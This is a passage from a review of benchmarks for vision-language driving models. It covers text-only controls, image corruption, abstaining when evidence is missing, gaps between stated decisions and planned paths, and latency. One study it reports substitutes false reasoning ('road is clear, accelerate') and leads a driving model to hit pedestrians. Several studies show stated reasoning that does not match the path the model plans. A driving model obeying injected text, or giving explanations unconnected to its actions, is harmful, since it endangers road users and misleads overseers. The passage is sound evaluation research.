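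Resampling doesn't seem to have removed the advantage of repeating a common answer. Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 kept answering "going ahead" whatever the images showed. It scored 50% on perception, so "going ahead" was probably still correct about half the time. If so, GPT-4o's 59% is only 9 points better than giving that answer to every question.

The questions about the ego vehicle's movement are less useful for testing whether a model uses the images. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the images, about the same as guessing, so removing them could hardly lower its score. People scored only 69.5%, probably because a single moment often doesn't show whether a car is about to turn.

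Equal totals also don't prove that a model ignored the images. GPT-4o could have used them when it had them and guessed when it didn't, getting different questions right each time. Only comparing its two answers to each question would settle this. The large drops are ambiguous too. Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL 72B scored well below chance on perception without images, so they weren't simply guessing. They may have replied that they couldn't see anything, which is the right response but counts as wrong here.

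The selection of questions may have made the problem look worse than it was. Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, because they took a correct answer as a sign that a single frame contained enough evidence. But GPT-4o may have worked out some answers from the wording alone, and those questions would have stayed in the test. All 12 models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

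For open questions, GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100. GPT-4o's planning score fell only from 75.8 to 73.2 without the images. The score of a model trained on DriveLM fell from 68.7 to 65.2 on planning, but from 44.3 to 4.7 on prediction. A model can evidently score well on planning by giving sensible general advice without seeing the scene.

### Questions that need the picture

The result of a text-only run depends on the questions as well as the model. For *DRIVINGVQA*, Corbière, Roburin and colleagues (2025) set out to collect questions that nobody could answer without seeing the picture. They started with practice questions for the French driving theory test, used GPT-4o mini to filter out those that didn't depend on the picture, and reviewed the exclusions by hand. This left 3,931 questions.

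In one of these, the driver is behind a truck and has to decide whether to overtake. The answer depends on a car in the rear-view mirror that is signalling to overtake as well. This is much like the merge with cameras.

Some questions have several correct options, and a candidate gets the point only by choosing all of them. On the 789 test questions, GPT-4o scored 59.1% with the picture and 33.1% without it. Random guessing scored 19.8%. Six people answered 240 of the questions between them and averaged 71.7%. That is below the French pass mark of 87.5%, but Corbière and colleagues note that the questions left after filtering tend to be the hardest.

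The picture therefore raised GPT-4o's score by 26 points, far more than the margin of error of about 3 points. Without it, GPT-4o still scored 13 points above random choice. Some of that advantage may come from clues in the wording, and some from learned patterns in which combinations of answers are unusual in such tests. A smaller model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, scored 33.5% with the picture, no better than GPT-4o without it.

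Without the image, GPT-4o lost nothing on DriveBench's perception questions but almost half its score on DrivingVQA, so much of the difference must come from the questions. DriveBench's filter favoured questions that GPT-4o got right with the image, whether or not it needed the image, while DrivingVQA's filter removed questions that could be answered without one.

### Fog, glare and dirty lenses

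A car rarely loses all its cameras, but fog, glare and dirt on the lens are routine. Corruption tests add this kind of damage to the images and compare a model's scores with and without it. DriveBench uses 15 kinds of damage, including snow, darkness, water on the lens, a failed camera, motion blur and transmission errors.

People did much worse with the damaged images. On questions about the ego vehicle's movement, their average score from the judge model fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. Without a text-only run, it is hard to tell whether a small drop like this means that the model is robust to image damage or that it does not use the images.

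The models could sometimes detect that an image was damaged, but they rarely mentioned it unless the question did. When Xie and colleagues named the damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points on dark images and by 9 on foggy ones. LLaVA-NeXT lost about 20 points on average and sometimes replied that it could not determine the answer from the image. LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly identified the type of weather damage about 70% of the time when asked, but naming the damage in a driving question hardly changed its accuracy.

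Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (October 2026) tested five newer or more specialised models, none with more than 10 billion parameters, in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They used four sets of driving questions and four kinds of image damage: glare, fog, motion blur and blurred patches on the lens. The table compares results on clean images with results on images with glare for DrivingVQA and for NuScenes-QA, whose questions are about objects in the scene.

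| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare | NuScenes-QA, clean | NuScenes-QA, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 45.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 36.4 |

On NuScenes-QA, four of the five models scored 5 to 13 points lower with glare, so they must have been using the images to some extent. Glare can hide a car that the model has to count. The fifth model, DriveFusionQA, was trained specifically on driving questions and scored slightly higher with glare, so it may have relied more on typical answers than on the images.

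No kind of damage lowered any model's score on DrivingVQA by more than about 2 points. The questions were supposed to require the picture, so perhaps the large objects that matter for answering them remain visible through glare and fog. But Mammen and colleagues did not run a text-only test, and the earlier one can't replace it because the scores aren't comparable. LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored 53.8% in their study and 33.5% in the original DrivingVQA study, which suggests that the scoring or the choice of questions differed.

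The researchers also measured how far each model's confidence differed from its accuracy. For Qwen3.5 on NuScenes-QA, the average gap grew from 49.5 points with clean images to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare, even though its accuracy fell by almost 13 points. A car that slows down whenever its model is unsure would not slow down in response to confidence that high.

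Making the relevant parts of an image stand out is a more direct way to test whether a model uses the image. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that finds the parts of the picture the model gives most weight to and emphasises them. On NuScenes-QA, this raised Alpamayo's accuracy by 8 points with clean images but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's by 4. Alpamayo also gained about 7 points on DrivingVQA, but some of that gain may come from having more room to reason, because the models could write up to 512 tokens with the method and only 128 without it.

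### Changing one thing at a time

Another control uses pairs of scenes that look alike but call for different answers. In the merge, for example, moving the car behind from 20 m to 150 m away raises the time to collision to 30 seconds and makes "merge now" a good answer.

For Drive-P2D, also known as AutoDriDM, Tang and colleagues collected 60 pairs of very similar photographs and asked for the best action in each photograph. They matched the photographs by overall similarity, so the two in a pair can differ in several details. LLaVA 7B chose correctly for 44.6% of the single pictures but never for both pictures in a pair. The percentages are consistent with 56 scored pairs, in which case the model got exactly one picture right in 50 of them. One would expect this if the correct actions usually differed within a pair and the model usually gave the same answer to both pictures.

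The larger LLaVA 72B got both pictures right in 21.4% of the pairs, close to the 23% expected from its score on single pictures if its successes were independent. Qwen 72B got both right in 10.7%, about half of the expected 20%.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, November 2026) keeps the scene and the question the same and changes the evidence. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions about nuScenes drives, each in two versions. One version includes all the camera views and moments needed for the answer. The other leaves out something essential, so the correct response is "abstain", which is one of the permitted answers.

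A weaker version can show every object in the question and still lack the evidence needed to answer it. Every object was still visible in about 60% of the weaker versions that the researchers checked. For example, a single frame may show a pedestrian clearly but not whether they are walking or standing still. In 117 of 120 questions checked, a reviewer agreed that the weaker version had too little evidence.

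The table shows results for 2,830 questions about the scene. A question counts in the last column only if the model answered the full version correctly and abstained on the other version.

| Model | Correct with enough evidence | Abstained without it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3 | 69.5 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | 49.3 | 17.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6 | 41.0 | 14.1 |
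| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5 | 29.3 | 8.6 |

How often the models abstained depended heavily on the type of question. When there was too little evidence to tell whether something was moving, Qwen3-VL still answered in 98% of cases and Gemma in 55%. Being able to locate the relevant objects didn't prevent this. In a separate task, Qwen3-VL correctly marked all the relevant objects for 52% of the motion questions, yet it handled only 1% of the motion pairs correctly.

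Nguyen and colleagues also gave Gemma the questions without any images. It then abstained on 96% of the questions that had enough evidence in their full version, and its accuracy on them fell from about 65% to 3%. GPT-4o kept answering without images in DriveBench, but the two results are not quite comparable, because Gemma could choose "abstain" and DriveBench offered no similar option. A text-only test alone would have made Gemma look very reliable, but it often answers when it has images that lack the information it needs.

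Training on examples of both versions quickly reduced how often the models answered without enough evidence, from 30.4% of cases to 0.4% for Gemma and from 50.7% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL. The share of pairs handled correctly rose to 81% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen3-VL. But the weaker version of a motion question lacks the frames from other moments, so a model could learn to abstain whenever it receives few frames, without judging what they show. The only reported run without images used the untrained Gemma, so it can't rule this out. Training also improved the answers themselves less. On questions about how two objects' positions change relative to each other, Gemma's accuracy with enough evidence rose only from 49% to 53%.

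A separate set of questions is about whether the ego vehicle should proceed, slow down or stop. The correct answers come from the researchers' own rules, which use thresholds such as 8 m for stopping and 20 m for slowing down. When the evidence was insufficient, four of the five models never abstained, and LLaVA-OneVision abstained in only 2.5% of cases. The models also did poorly when the evidence was sufficient. The best, InternVL3.5, scored 63%, while always answering "slow" would score 77%. Molmo2-ER scored 6.2%, the same as always answering "proceed".

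It is less clear that a model should abstain from choosing an action. If a parked van hides the kerb in the school zone, the driver still has to choose a speed, and "slow" is a sensible answer because the driver can't see the kerb. DriveAnswer would mark that answer wrong. Its full versions also include frames from after the moment of decision, which no driver would have.

Neither the October nor the November study included the largest commercial models, so their results may not hold for those.

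### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Even when the correct action depends on the picture, a model can choose it without understanding the picture. *DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the link between understanding and choosing with 16,185 questions about 2,610 scenes, recorded by test users of cars from the Chinese manufacturer Li Auto. Some questions ask for the correct action, which is what the driver did, after reviewers removed mistakes and illegal manoeuvres. Others test whether the model sees the relevant things and understands what they mean for the car being driven. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores.

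| Subject | Seeing | Understanding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 89.5 | 96.7 | 99.4 |
| Fixed obstacles | 85.9 | 99.0 | 91.3 |
| Road markings | 73.1 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| Following the route | 71.3 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Traffic signs | 83.2 | 87.1 | 83.1 |
| Traffic lights | 67.2 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Choosing an efficient lane | 82.8 | 85.6 | 61.1 |

For road markings, GPT-4.1 chose the right action 20 percentage points more often than it read the markings correctly. If every action question had a matching question about the markings in the same scene, GPT-4.1 would have chosen the right action while misreading the markings in at least a fifth of the scenes. But the questions aren't matched one to one, and the ones about reading the markings may be harder.

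Hao and colleagues also examined actions that GPT-4.1 got wrong on its own but right with hints about the scene. They found that, without hints, GPT-4.1 usually chose to stop and wait at traffic lights, and tended to slow down and wait when there was an obstacle, even where the markings allowed overtaking. As in the theory tests, such caution earns points whenever braking is right, so a model could get the school zone right without detecting the child. It loses points only where waiting is wrong, which may help explain the low scores for traffic lights and efficient lanes.

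One of DriveAction's main results is that accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average "without vision input", a phrase that is easy to misread because the models still received three camera frames. They were missing a set of hints, which were questions about what was visible together with the correct answers. GPT-4.1 scored 90.4% with all the hints and 81.7% with none.

The wording of the questions may also explain part of that 81.7%, but DriveAction has no text-only run to check this against. In one question, the route bears right in 83 m, the written instruction is to use the rightmost lane, and the task is to choose which way to change lanes. A reader could guess "right" without seeing the road, although GPT-4.1 chose to stay in its lane.

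Tang and colleagues measured how perception and decision scores relate in Drive-P2D. For two Qwen models, the correlations between different tasks were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Scores on the decision tasks had a mild positive correlation with scores on recognising objects. Even a correlation of 0.2 would make a noticeable difference. Qwen 72B identified the most important object in 68% of cases and chose the best action in 55%. If the correlation between these were 0.2, it would choose the best action about 62% of the time when it had found the object and 40% of the time when it hadn't. A weak correlation can mean that the model brakes without having seen the hazard, or that it represents the hazard internally but the hazard hardly affects its choice.

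The models' written reasoning gives some further evidence. People who examined it found errors behind some of the correct answers. Faulty logic was the most common problem. The models also often missed cues such as brake lights or described objects that weren't there. But the written reasoning may not be what led to the answer, so a sound explanation doesn't prove that a model used the picture.

Scores on dangerous scenes suggest that caution can make up for poor perception. In Drive-P2D's high-risk scenes, Llama 90B chose the best action 59.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% over all scenes. Yet in the high-risk scenes it scored 9 points lower on judging the state of an object, such as the colour of a traffic light, and 8 points lower on recognising special factors such as roadworks. Drive-P2D counts a scene as high-risk only if the driver must act immediately, for example by braking or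 yielding, so a model that tends to brake will do better on these scenes whatever it sees. The score for always choosing "slow down" would show how much of the 15-point gain this explains.

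## Whether the vehicle does what the answer says

A model can detect the faster car in the rear camera image, correctly choose C, "decelerate and merge behind", and then plan a path in which the vehicle speeds up. In a vision-language-action model, the answer and the path are separate outputs, and how well they agree depends largely on how the developers connected them.

### Four ways to connect a decision to a path

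The simplest way is to have the model write both as text, first a decision such as "decelerate" and then a list of coordinates. The decision can influence the coordinates that follow, but it may not. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Commit2Drive, add that the coordinates are imprecise because a language model writes numbers as word fragments that don't inherently represent distance. In the merge, an error of a few metres would use up much of the 20 m gap.

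ORION, a 2025 model, has a separate planner. Its language part answers questions about the scene and passes an internal signal to the planner, which draws the path without reading the written answer. Both outputs start from the same view of the scene, so they may well agree. But if the answer is "decelerate" and the path accelerates, no part of the system corrects either one.

In *MindDrive* (2025), a "Decision Expert" names a manoeuvre and an "Action Expert" turns it into a path. The decision has little effect if the available paths are all alike. Zhang and colleagues compared the paths for the model's seven speed decisions and found that on 86% of frames they all amounted to the same manoeuvre. In one scene, a construction site blocked the lane and MindDrive chose "maintain moderate speed", but the vehicle would have braked to a stop on all seven paths.

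In Commit2Drive, training penalises any path that doesn't carry out the decision and its target number, so the decision constrains the path. But this constraint covers only one plan at a time.

### The say-do gap

The *say-do gap* is the share of frames in which a model's stated decision contradicts the path it plans:

say-do gap = frames where decision and planned path differ / all frames

The *say-exec gap* compares the decision with the path that the vehicle actually drives over the same period.

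Zhang and colleagues label each path by the speed at its end. A path that ends below 0.5 m/s counts as "stop". Otherwise, a change of more than 1 m/s counts as "slow down" or "accelerate", and anything smaller counts as "keep speed". In the school zone, if a model answers "slow down" and plans to go from 50 to 47 km/h, its answer would contradict its path, because a change of only 0.8 m/s counts as "keep speed".

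The table shows both gaps in percent, measured while the models drove Bench2Drive's simulated routes. The "yield" columns only distinguish stopping or slowing down from everything else. ORION doesn't name one of the four speed decisions, so it has only the yield figures.

| Model | Routes | Say-do, four decisions | Say-do, yield | Say-exec, four decisions | Say-exec, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
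| MindDrive | 219 | 83.5 | 19.8 | 69.6 | 59.9 |
| ORION | 219 | – | 23.8 | – | 65.7 |
| SimLingo | 220 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| Commit2Drive | 10 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 52.4 | 39.8 |

MindDrive's 83.5% probably overstates the problem. Three of its seven decisions are to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed, and Zhang and colleagues translated all three as "keep speed". Pulling away from a standstill to reach a moderate speed therefore counts as a contradiction. About three quarters of MindDrive's contradictions paired a "maintain" decision with an accelerating path.

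The yield figures avoid that problem, but they make decisions and paths look more closely linked than they are. Two unrelated outputs would also agree often if both rarely called for yielding. Given how often each did, unrelated decisions and paths would have differed on about 24% of frames for MindDrive and 25% for ORION. The measured differences were only slightly smaller, at 19.8% and 23.8%.

SimLingo writes a short commentary on what it is doing. Its planner followed direct instructions to stop, slow down or speed up in 94% to nearly 100% of cases. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's own commentary with a different decision, the path followed the new decision only 32% of the time. SimLingo's developers had trained it to follow instructions from outside, but not its own commentary.

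### Training the path to follow the decision

A planner that is given a decision may still ignore it, because a recorded drive contains only one decision per scene and the planner can learn to reproduce the recorded path from the scene alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained their planner on the alternative decisions that had passed their simulation checks, each with its own path. In the school zone, the same images might appear once with a path that slows to 30 km/h and once with a path that stops, so the planner would have to use the decision to draw the right path.

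The training penalty for each path has three parts: its distance from the target path, how far its final speed falls outside the range for the decision, and the error in the target number. The range includes a margin of 0.3 m/s. For "slow down" from 13.9 m/s, the path must end at 12.6 m/s or less to avoid the speed penalty.

This nearly closed the say-do gap. The 1.8% comes from only ten routes, but MindDrive's gap on the same routes was 80.1%. The remaining 1.8% seems to come from the measurement, because Commit2Drive's decisions refer to the next 3 seconds, while the comparison used 2.5 seconds for every model. Over the full 3 seconds, Zhang and colleagues found no contradiction in 1,769 frames. When they forced a different decision on the model, the path followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. When they left the extra decisions and paths out of training,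 the say-do gap rose from 2% to 25%.

But agreement between decision and path didn't prevent collisions. On two routes that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, MindDrive's decision conflicted with its path on 94% and 44% of frames, while Commit2Drive's did so on 6% and 5%. Each model had one collision on each route. In another experiment, simple rules replaced the decision at red lights and when a collision was close. The planned path followed the rules in 7,372 of 7,375 cases, but the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6.

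### Why the car still drives differently

Commit2Drive's plans almost always match its decisions, but 52.4% of its decisions differ from what the car then does, because the car never carries out a whole plan. In these tests, the model makes a new plan at every step of the simulation, 20 times per simulated second. Each plan controls the car for only 0.05 seconds, so the 2.5 seconds used for the comparison contain about 50 plans.

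Suppose every plan in the school zone holds 50 km/h for half a second and then brakes to 30 km/h. Each plan matches the decision "slow down", so the say-do gap is zero. But the car drives only the first 0.05 seconds of each plan before a new plan replaces it, so it never brakes.

The decision can also change from one step to the next. Sometimes it should, for example if the child walks away from the kerb, so a say-exec gap of zero isn't the goal. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much of the 52.4% comes from sensible changes, from switching back and forth between decisions or from repeatedly delayed braking. They leave the consistency of successive decisions to future work.

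SimLingo shows the opposite pattern, with a say-do gap of 49.3% and a say-exec gap of 21.0%. Almost three quarters of its frames came from situations where the car was barely moving or had a reason to stop, such as a red light. In those frames, the commentary disagreed with the plan about yielding 52% of the time, but with the car's actual motion 12% of the time. This could happen if the commentary is "wait" and the car waits, while its plan is already to move forward.

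### A hazard that barely changes the path

The say-do gap doesn't show why a path is unsafe. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied this in Alpamayo-1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters. It writes one sentence of reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers separate three possible causes of an unsafe plan:

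- The model does not represent the hazard internally.
- The planner cannot produce a path that brakes in time.
- The model represents the hazard and the planner could brake, but the hazard has too little influence on the path.

They call the last of these a *perception-action binding gap*. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better cameras or more training on recognising objects would help with the first but might not help with the last.

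For the main test, Cercola and colleagues built pairs of scenes in CARLA. Both scenes in a pair had the same road, lighting and ego vehicle motion, but only one had a stationary obstacle in the lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. The model generated six paths per scene. In 144 scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the paths entered the space the obstacle occupied. In 91 scenes at new locations, 65.0% did.

To find out whether the model represented the obstacle, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal visual data. The classifier scored 0.998 at telling scenes with an obstacle from empty ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This rules out the first cause, at least for these scenes. It doesn't prove that the planner used the information, since a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use.

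The model partly responded to the obstacle. At 8 m, the vehicle braked nearly to a stop in most paths but still reached the obstacle. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because 8 m wasn't enough room to stop. Even when the researchers later supplied the obstacle's exact position, 14.5% of paths entered its space, all of them at 8 m. So about a quarter of the original 58.1% may be due to the short distance rather than the model.

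### What the plan responds to

Cercola and colleagues then removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips of real driving. Removing the record of the vehicle's own recent motion changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. On 120 more unusual clips, with roadworks or dense pedestrian traffic, it changed the distance about 12 times as much. Exchanging the reasoning text had the smallest effect. The cameras had much more influence on steering, the sideways part of the path.

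Physics explains some of this dominance. A car travelling at a steady 50 km/h covers 89 m in 6.4 seconds, so a planner that doesn't know the car's speed can't place the path correctly. In a test on 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the length of the planned path correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the object (0.01). This result has a similar weakness. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the driver had no need to brake for them, so the distance shouldn't have mattered much. The paired scenes are stronger evidence because a good plan had to change from one scene to the other.

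Another experiment compared the written reasoning with the planned path. The researchers placed a stopped car 8 m ahead, first in line with the lane and then broadside across it. Turning the car raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned stopping point moved only 0.41 m, closer to the car.

Two details may explain part of this apparent failure. Most paths at 8 m already ended in a near-stop, so there was little left to shorten. And if the 8 m refers to the centre of the car, as the distances in the study's repair method do, turning an ordinary car moves its nearest side about 1.3 m further away, so a slightly longer path would be reasonable. Cercola and colleagues also treat the result only as supporting evidence, because turning the car changes the image as well as the reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a test based only on the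 reasoning would record a large improvement where the driving hardly changed.

### The same failure when the model drives

A single plan might not matter if the model corrects itself as it gets closer. To check this, the researchers had Alpamayo-1.5 drive through simulations reconstructed from real recordings. In 24 scenes, they placed a stationary car 40 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and compared each run with one in the unaltered scene. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Of the 18 scenes the model drove cleanly when unaltered, 13 ended in a collision when the car was added. When the obstacle was 8 to 24 m ahead, gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would still have been enough to stop.

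An added car might look unnatural to the model, so a stricter test used cars that were already in the recordings. A car ahead followed its recorded route and then either drove on or stopped. In 24 of the 38 scenes, the ego vehicle had to brake to avoid the stopped car. The model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the runs in which the car drove on, but it hit the stopped car in 13 of those 24 scenes.

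Other models may have similar problems. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a stopped vehicle in the way, although it often mentioned the vehicle when there was one. Cercola and colleagues caution that the models differ in too many ways for the results to establish a common cause.

### Repairing the path while the model generates it

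If the planner couldn't brake at all, the second cause would explain the collisions. The researchers tested this without retraining the model, by changing how it generates a path. Alpamayo-1.5 starts with random noise and turns it into a path in small steps. At each step, the repair adds a correction:

new path = old path + model's step − η · ∇E

Here *E* is a penalty that grows when the path goes past a safe stopping point, ∇*E* is the direction in which it grows fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. The path therefore moves towards lower penalties while it takes shape. The safe stopping distance is

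safe distance = distance to obstacle's centre − half its length − length of the ego vehicle's front − buffer

Suppose the centre of a stopped car is 20 m ahead, half its length is 2.5 m, the ego vehicle's front is 4 m ahead of the point where the path starts, and the buffer is 1 m. The path should then end within 12.5 m.

With exact obstacle positions from the simulator, the share of paths that entered the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new locations. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none, with a median clearance of 18 m. So the planner can produce paths that brake, and the second cause can't explain the failure either. The best remaining explanation is that the hazard has too little influence on the path.

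The repair isn't ready for a car, because a car doesn't receive exact positions from a simulator. In the example above, overestimating the distance by 3 m would put the stopping point 2 m inside the obstacle. When Cercola and colleagues estimated the distance from the model's internal visual data instead of taking it from the simulator, the average error at new locations was 3.3 m, and 28.6% of paths still entered the obstacle's space. A better method of reading the same data reduced the error to 2.2 m and the share to 11.7%.

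The system also has to detect when to brake. In the runs without collisions, the correction was always on. An automatic trigger trained on CARLA images stopped working in the reconstructed scenes. After retraining, it could distinguish a vehicle from an empty road, but it could not reliably distinguish a stopped car from one driving normally, so a car using it might brake for ordinary traffic. All the hazards in the study were simulated, so how often the same failure happens on real roads is unknown.

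### Whether the written reasoning steers the path

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning can affect its driving considerably. They replaced the model's reasoning while it drove in CARLA. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to travel over 2 seconds by only 0.39 m. But the model received this text at every step, and after 5.9 seconds the ego vehicle was 20 m behind where it would otherwise have been. A small effect on each plan can therefore add up, which the single-plan tests by Cercola and colleagues could not show.

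The researchers also supplied the false text "road is clear, accelerate" when there was a real obstacle. Without this text, the model had stopped every time. With it, the ego vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The model still always stopped for a stopped car filling the lane. Wrong reasoning might therefore do the most harm in the school zone, where the child stands at the kerb.

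It isn't clear why Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped for the car here but so often hit one in the other study. The speeds, distances and images all differed. CARLA's images are also unlike the real recordings the model learned from, which may have made it rely more on text. For this reason, the researchers describe their effect sizes as upper limits.

ORION's path also changed when the researchers replaced its text, but the meaning didn't seem to matter. A text that had once led to braking shortened the planned distance by 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 m. Yet ORION's text and actions agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, more often than Alpamayo's did in most situations. This agreement rate also looks much better than the one Zhang and colleagues found, partly because the scoring was more lenient. For example, "maintain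 speed" in a slow car counted as a decision to accelerate.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that reasoning must agree with action to be faithful, but that agreement alone is not enough. AutoVLA, which writes its reasoning before choosing from a set of small movements, is an example. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found that AutoVLA's path went to the side named in its reasoning in 187 of 202 cases. But when they inserted a decision from a different scene, the path moved on average only 0.01 m more than after a harmless rewording. Blanking the cameras moved it by 2.37 m. The text and the path probably agreed because both followed from the same images and instructions.

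For Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. The path ended on the side named in the reasoning in only 71 of 155 cases, about as often as expected by chance. This may understate how often the path followed the reasoning, because the comparison used only whether the path ended to the left or right of its starting direction. If the road bends right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up on the right.

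### Opposite requests in the same scene

A passenger's request is a decision made outside the model. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models carry out such requests by giving them two conflicting ones in the same scene, such as turning left and going straight on, both of which are safe and possible. A model that turns left regardless of the request would succeed at one without following either.

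In CARLA, six models attempted 64 pairs of opposite requests, each in three wordings. They carried out 118 of 2,304 requests, and in 93.2% of these successes, the same model failed at the opposite request. You et al. argue from this that success at one request is weak evidence that language controls the car. But such a high percentage is almost inevitable when success is so rare. Alpamayo 1.5 carried out about 8% of its requests, so even if its successes were spread at random, it would fail at the opposite request in about 92% of them. The actual figure was 27 of 31, or 87%. LMDrive's results better fit a fixed habit of driving the same way whatever the request, since it carried out 47 requests, the most of the six, but never both in a pair.

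The tests in reconstructed real scenes are more informative. Alpamayo 1.5 completed all 60 runs without a collision or leaving the road, and it scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the reference path. Yet it carried out only 7 of the 60 requests, and never both requests in a pair. In one scene, it was asked to stay in its lane in one run and to move one lane to the left in the other. It got the full progress score both times but failed to make the lane change. SimLingo drove less safely overall, but it achieved the only pair completed in these scenes, driving at 3 to 7 km/h in one run and 8 to 12 km/h in the other, as requested.

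### How far the car travels while the model reasons

A decision that is right when the model starts reasoning can also be wrong by the time the path is ready. In the study by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 took 2.3 seconds to produce each set of six paths. At 50 km/h, a car travels 32 m in that time, so the ego vehicle in the school zone would pass the child before its first path was ready. In the merge, if the ego vehicle held its speed, the gap would shrink from 20 m to 8.5 m during the calculation.

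Smaller models are much faster. Commit2Drive needs about 0.26 seconds per plan on a desktop graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.6 m. Most of that time is spent processing the images. Stating the decision takes only 0.04 seconds because the model doesn't write out long reasoning. Timings depend heavily on the hardware and on what they include. ORION took 0.25 seconds in the same measurements, but the MindDrive paper had reported 1.1 seconds for it on a different card.

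The driving scores don't reflect these delays. The simulator pauses while the model calculates, so 0.05 simulated seconds pass between plans. In a real car, Commit2Drive could produce about four plans per second instead of 20.

In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters for use in cars. An AI-generated summary accompanying the announcement puts the time from camera image to path on NVIDIA's in-car computer at 0.16 to 0.19 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.5 m. The model saves time by reasoning only when needed. Question tests are therefore less representative of its driving, because they always prompt an answer, while on the road the model may not reason about the scene at all.

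### What a test of answers alone would miss

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked both the reasoning and the path in 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged the reasoning sound in 100 of them, meaning that it fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. In 26 of those 100, the path contradicted the reasoning. A test of the reasoning alone would have passed all 100, but only 74 of the 150 outputs had both sound reasoning and a path that matched it. Of the 26 contradictory paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

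The merge would be a particularly weak case. The reasoning was sound in only 16 of 42 outputs about lane changes and 3 of 8 about yielding, compared with 61 of 75 about keeping the lane. The researchers chose the 150 outputs to cover many situations, and one person labelled most of them, so the counts don't show how often such failures happen in normal driving.

A test of answers can also underestimate how well a model drives. Zhang and colleagues compared ORION with an expert driver on recorded scenes. ORION's stated decision about yielding matched the expert's in 49% of cases, but its planned path matched in 80%. Training that mainly rewards good paths can improve the driving without improving the answers as much.

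Such a test therefore needs to record the planned path along with the answer and compare the paths for paired scenes, such as the school zone with and without the child. A closed-loop run would still be needed to find out whether the car brakes, because each plan in a series can be good yet postpone the braking.

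## Whether test scores predict safe driving

If scores on driving questions predict driving, the models that answer best should also drive best. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested this directly. It asked 15 open models 14,000 questions and then had them drive 100 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, including merging, yielding and meeting pedestrians.

### Fifteen models that answered and then drove

The questions fall into three levels. Perception questions cover what a single image shows, such as the number of vehicles or the distance to the nearest one. Context questions require a model to combine images from several cameras or moments, or to work out where two objects are relative to each other. Reasoning questions involve either predicting what another road user will do next or putting shuffled images in order. Neither task involves deciding what the ego vehicle should do, so the merge and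 school-zone items wouldn't belong at this level.

While driving, each model received the front camera image, an overhead view of the route, the car's speed and the next few points on the route. It output a steering value and a target speed four times per simulated second. The table shows seven of the models. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | All questions | All driving | Merging | Yielding |
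|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 54.5 | 9.4 | 2.5 | 16.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 45.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| ReasonDrive 7B | 43.1 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 49.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
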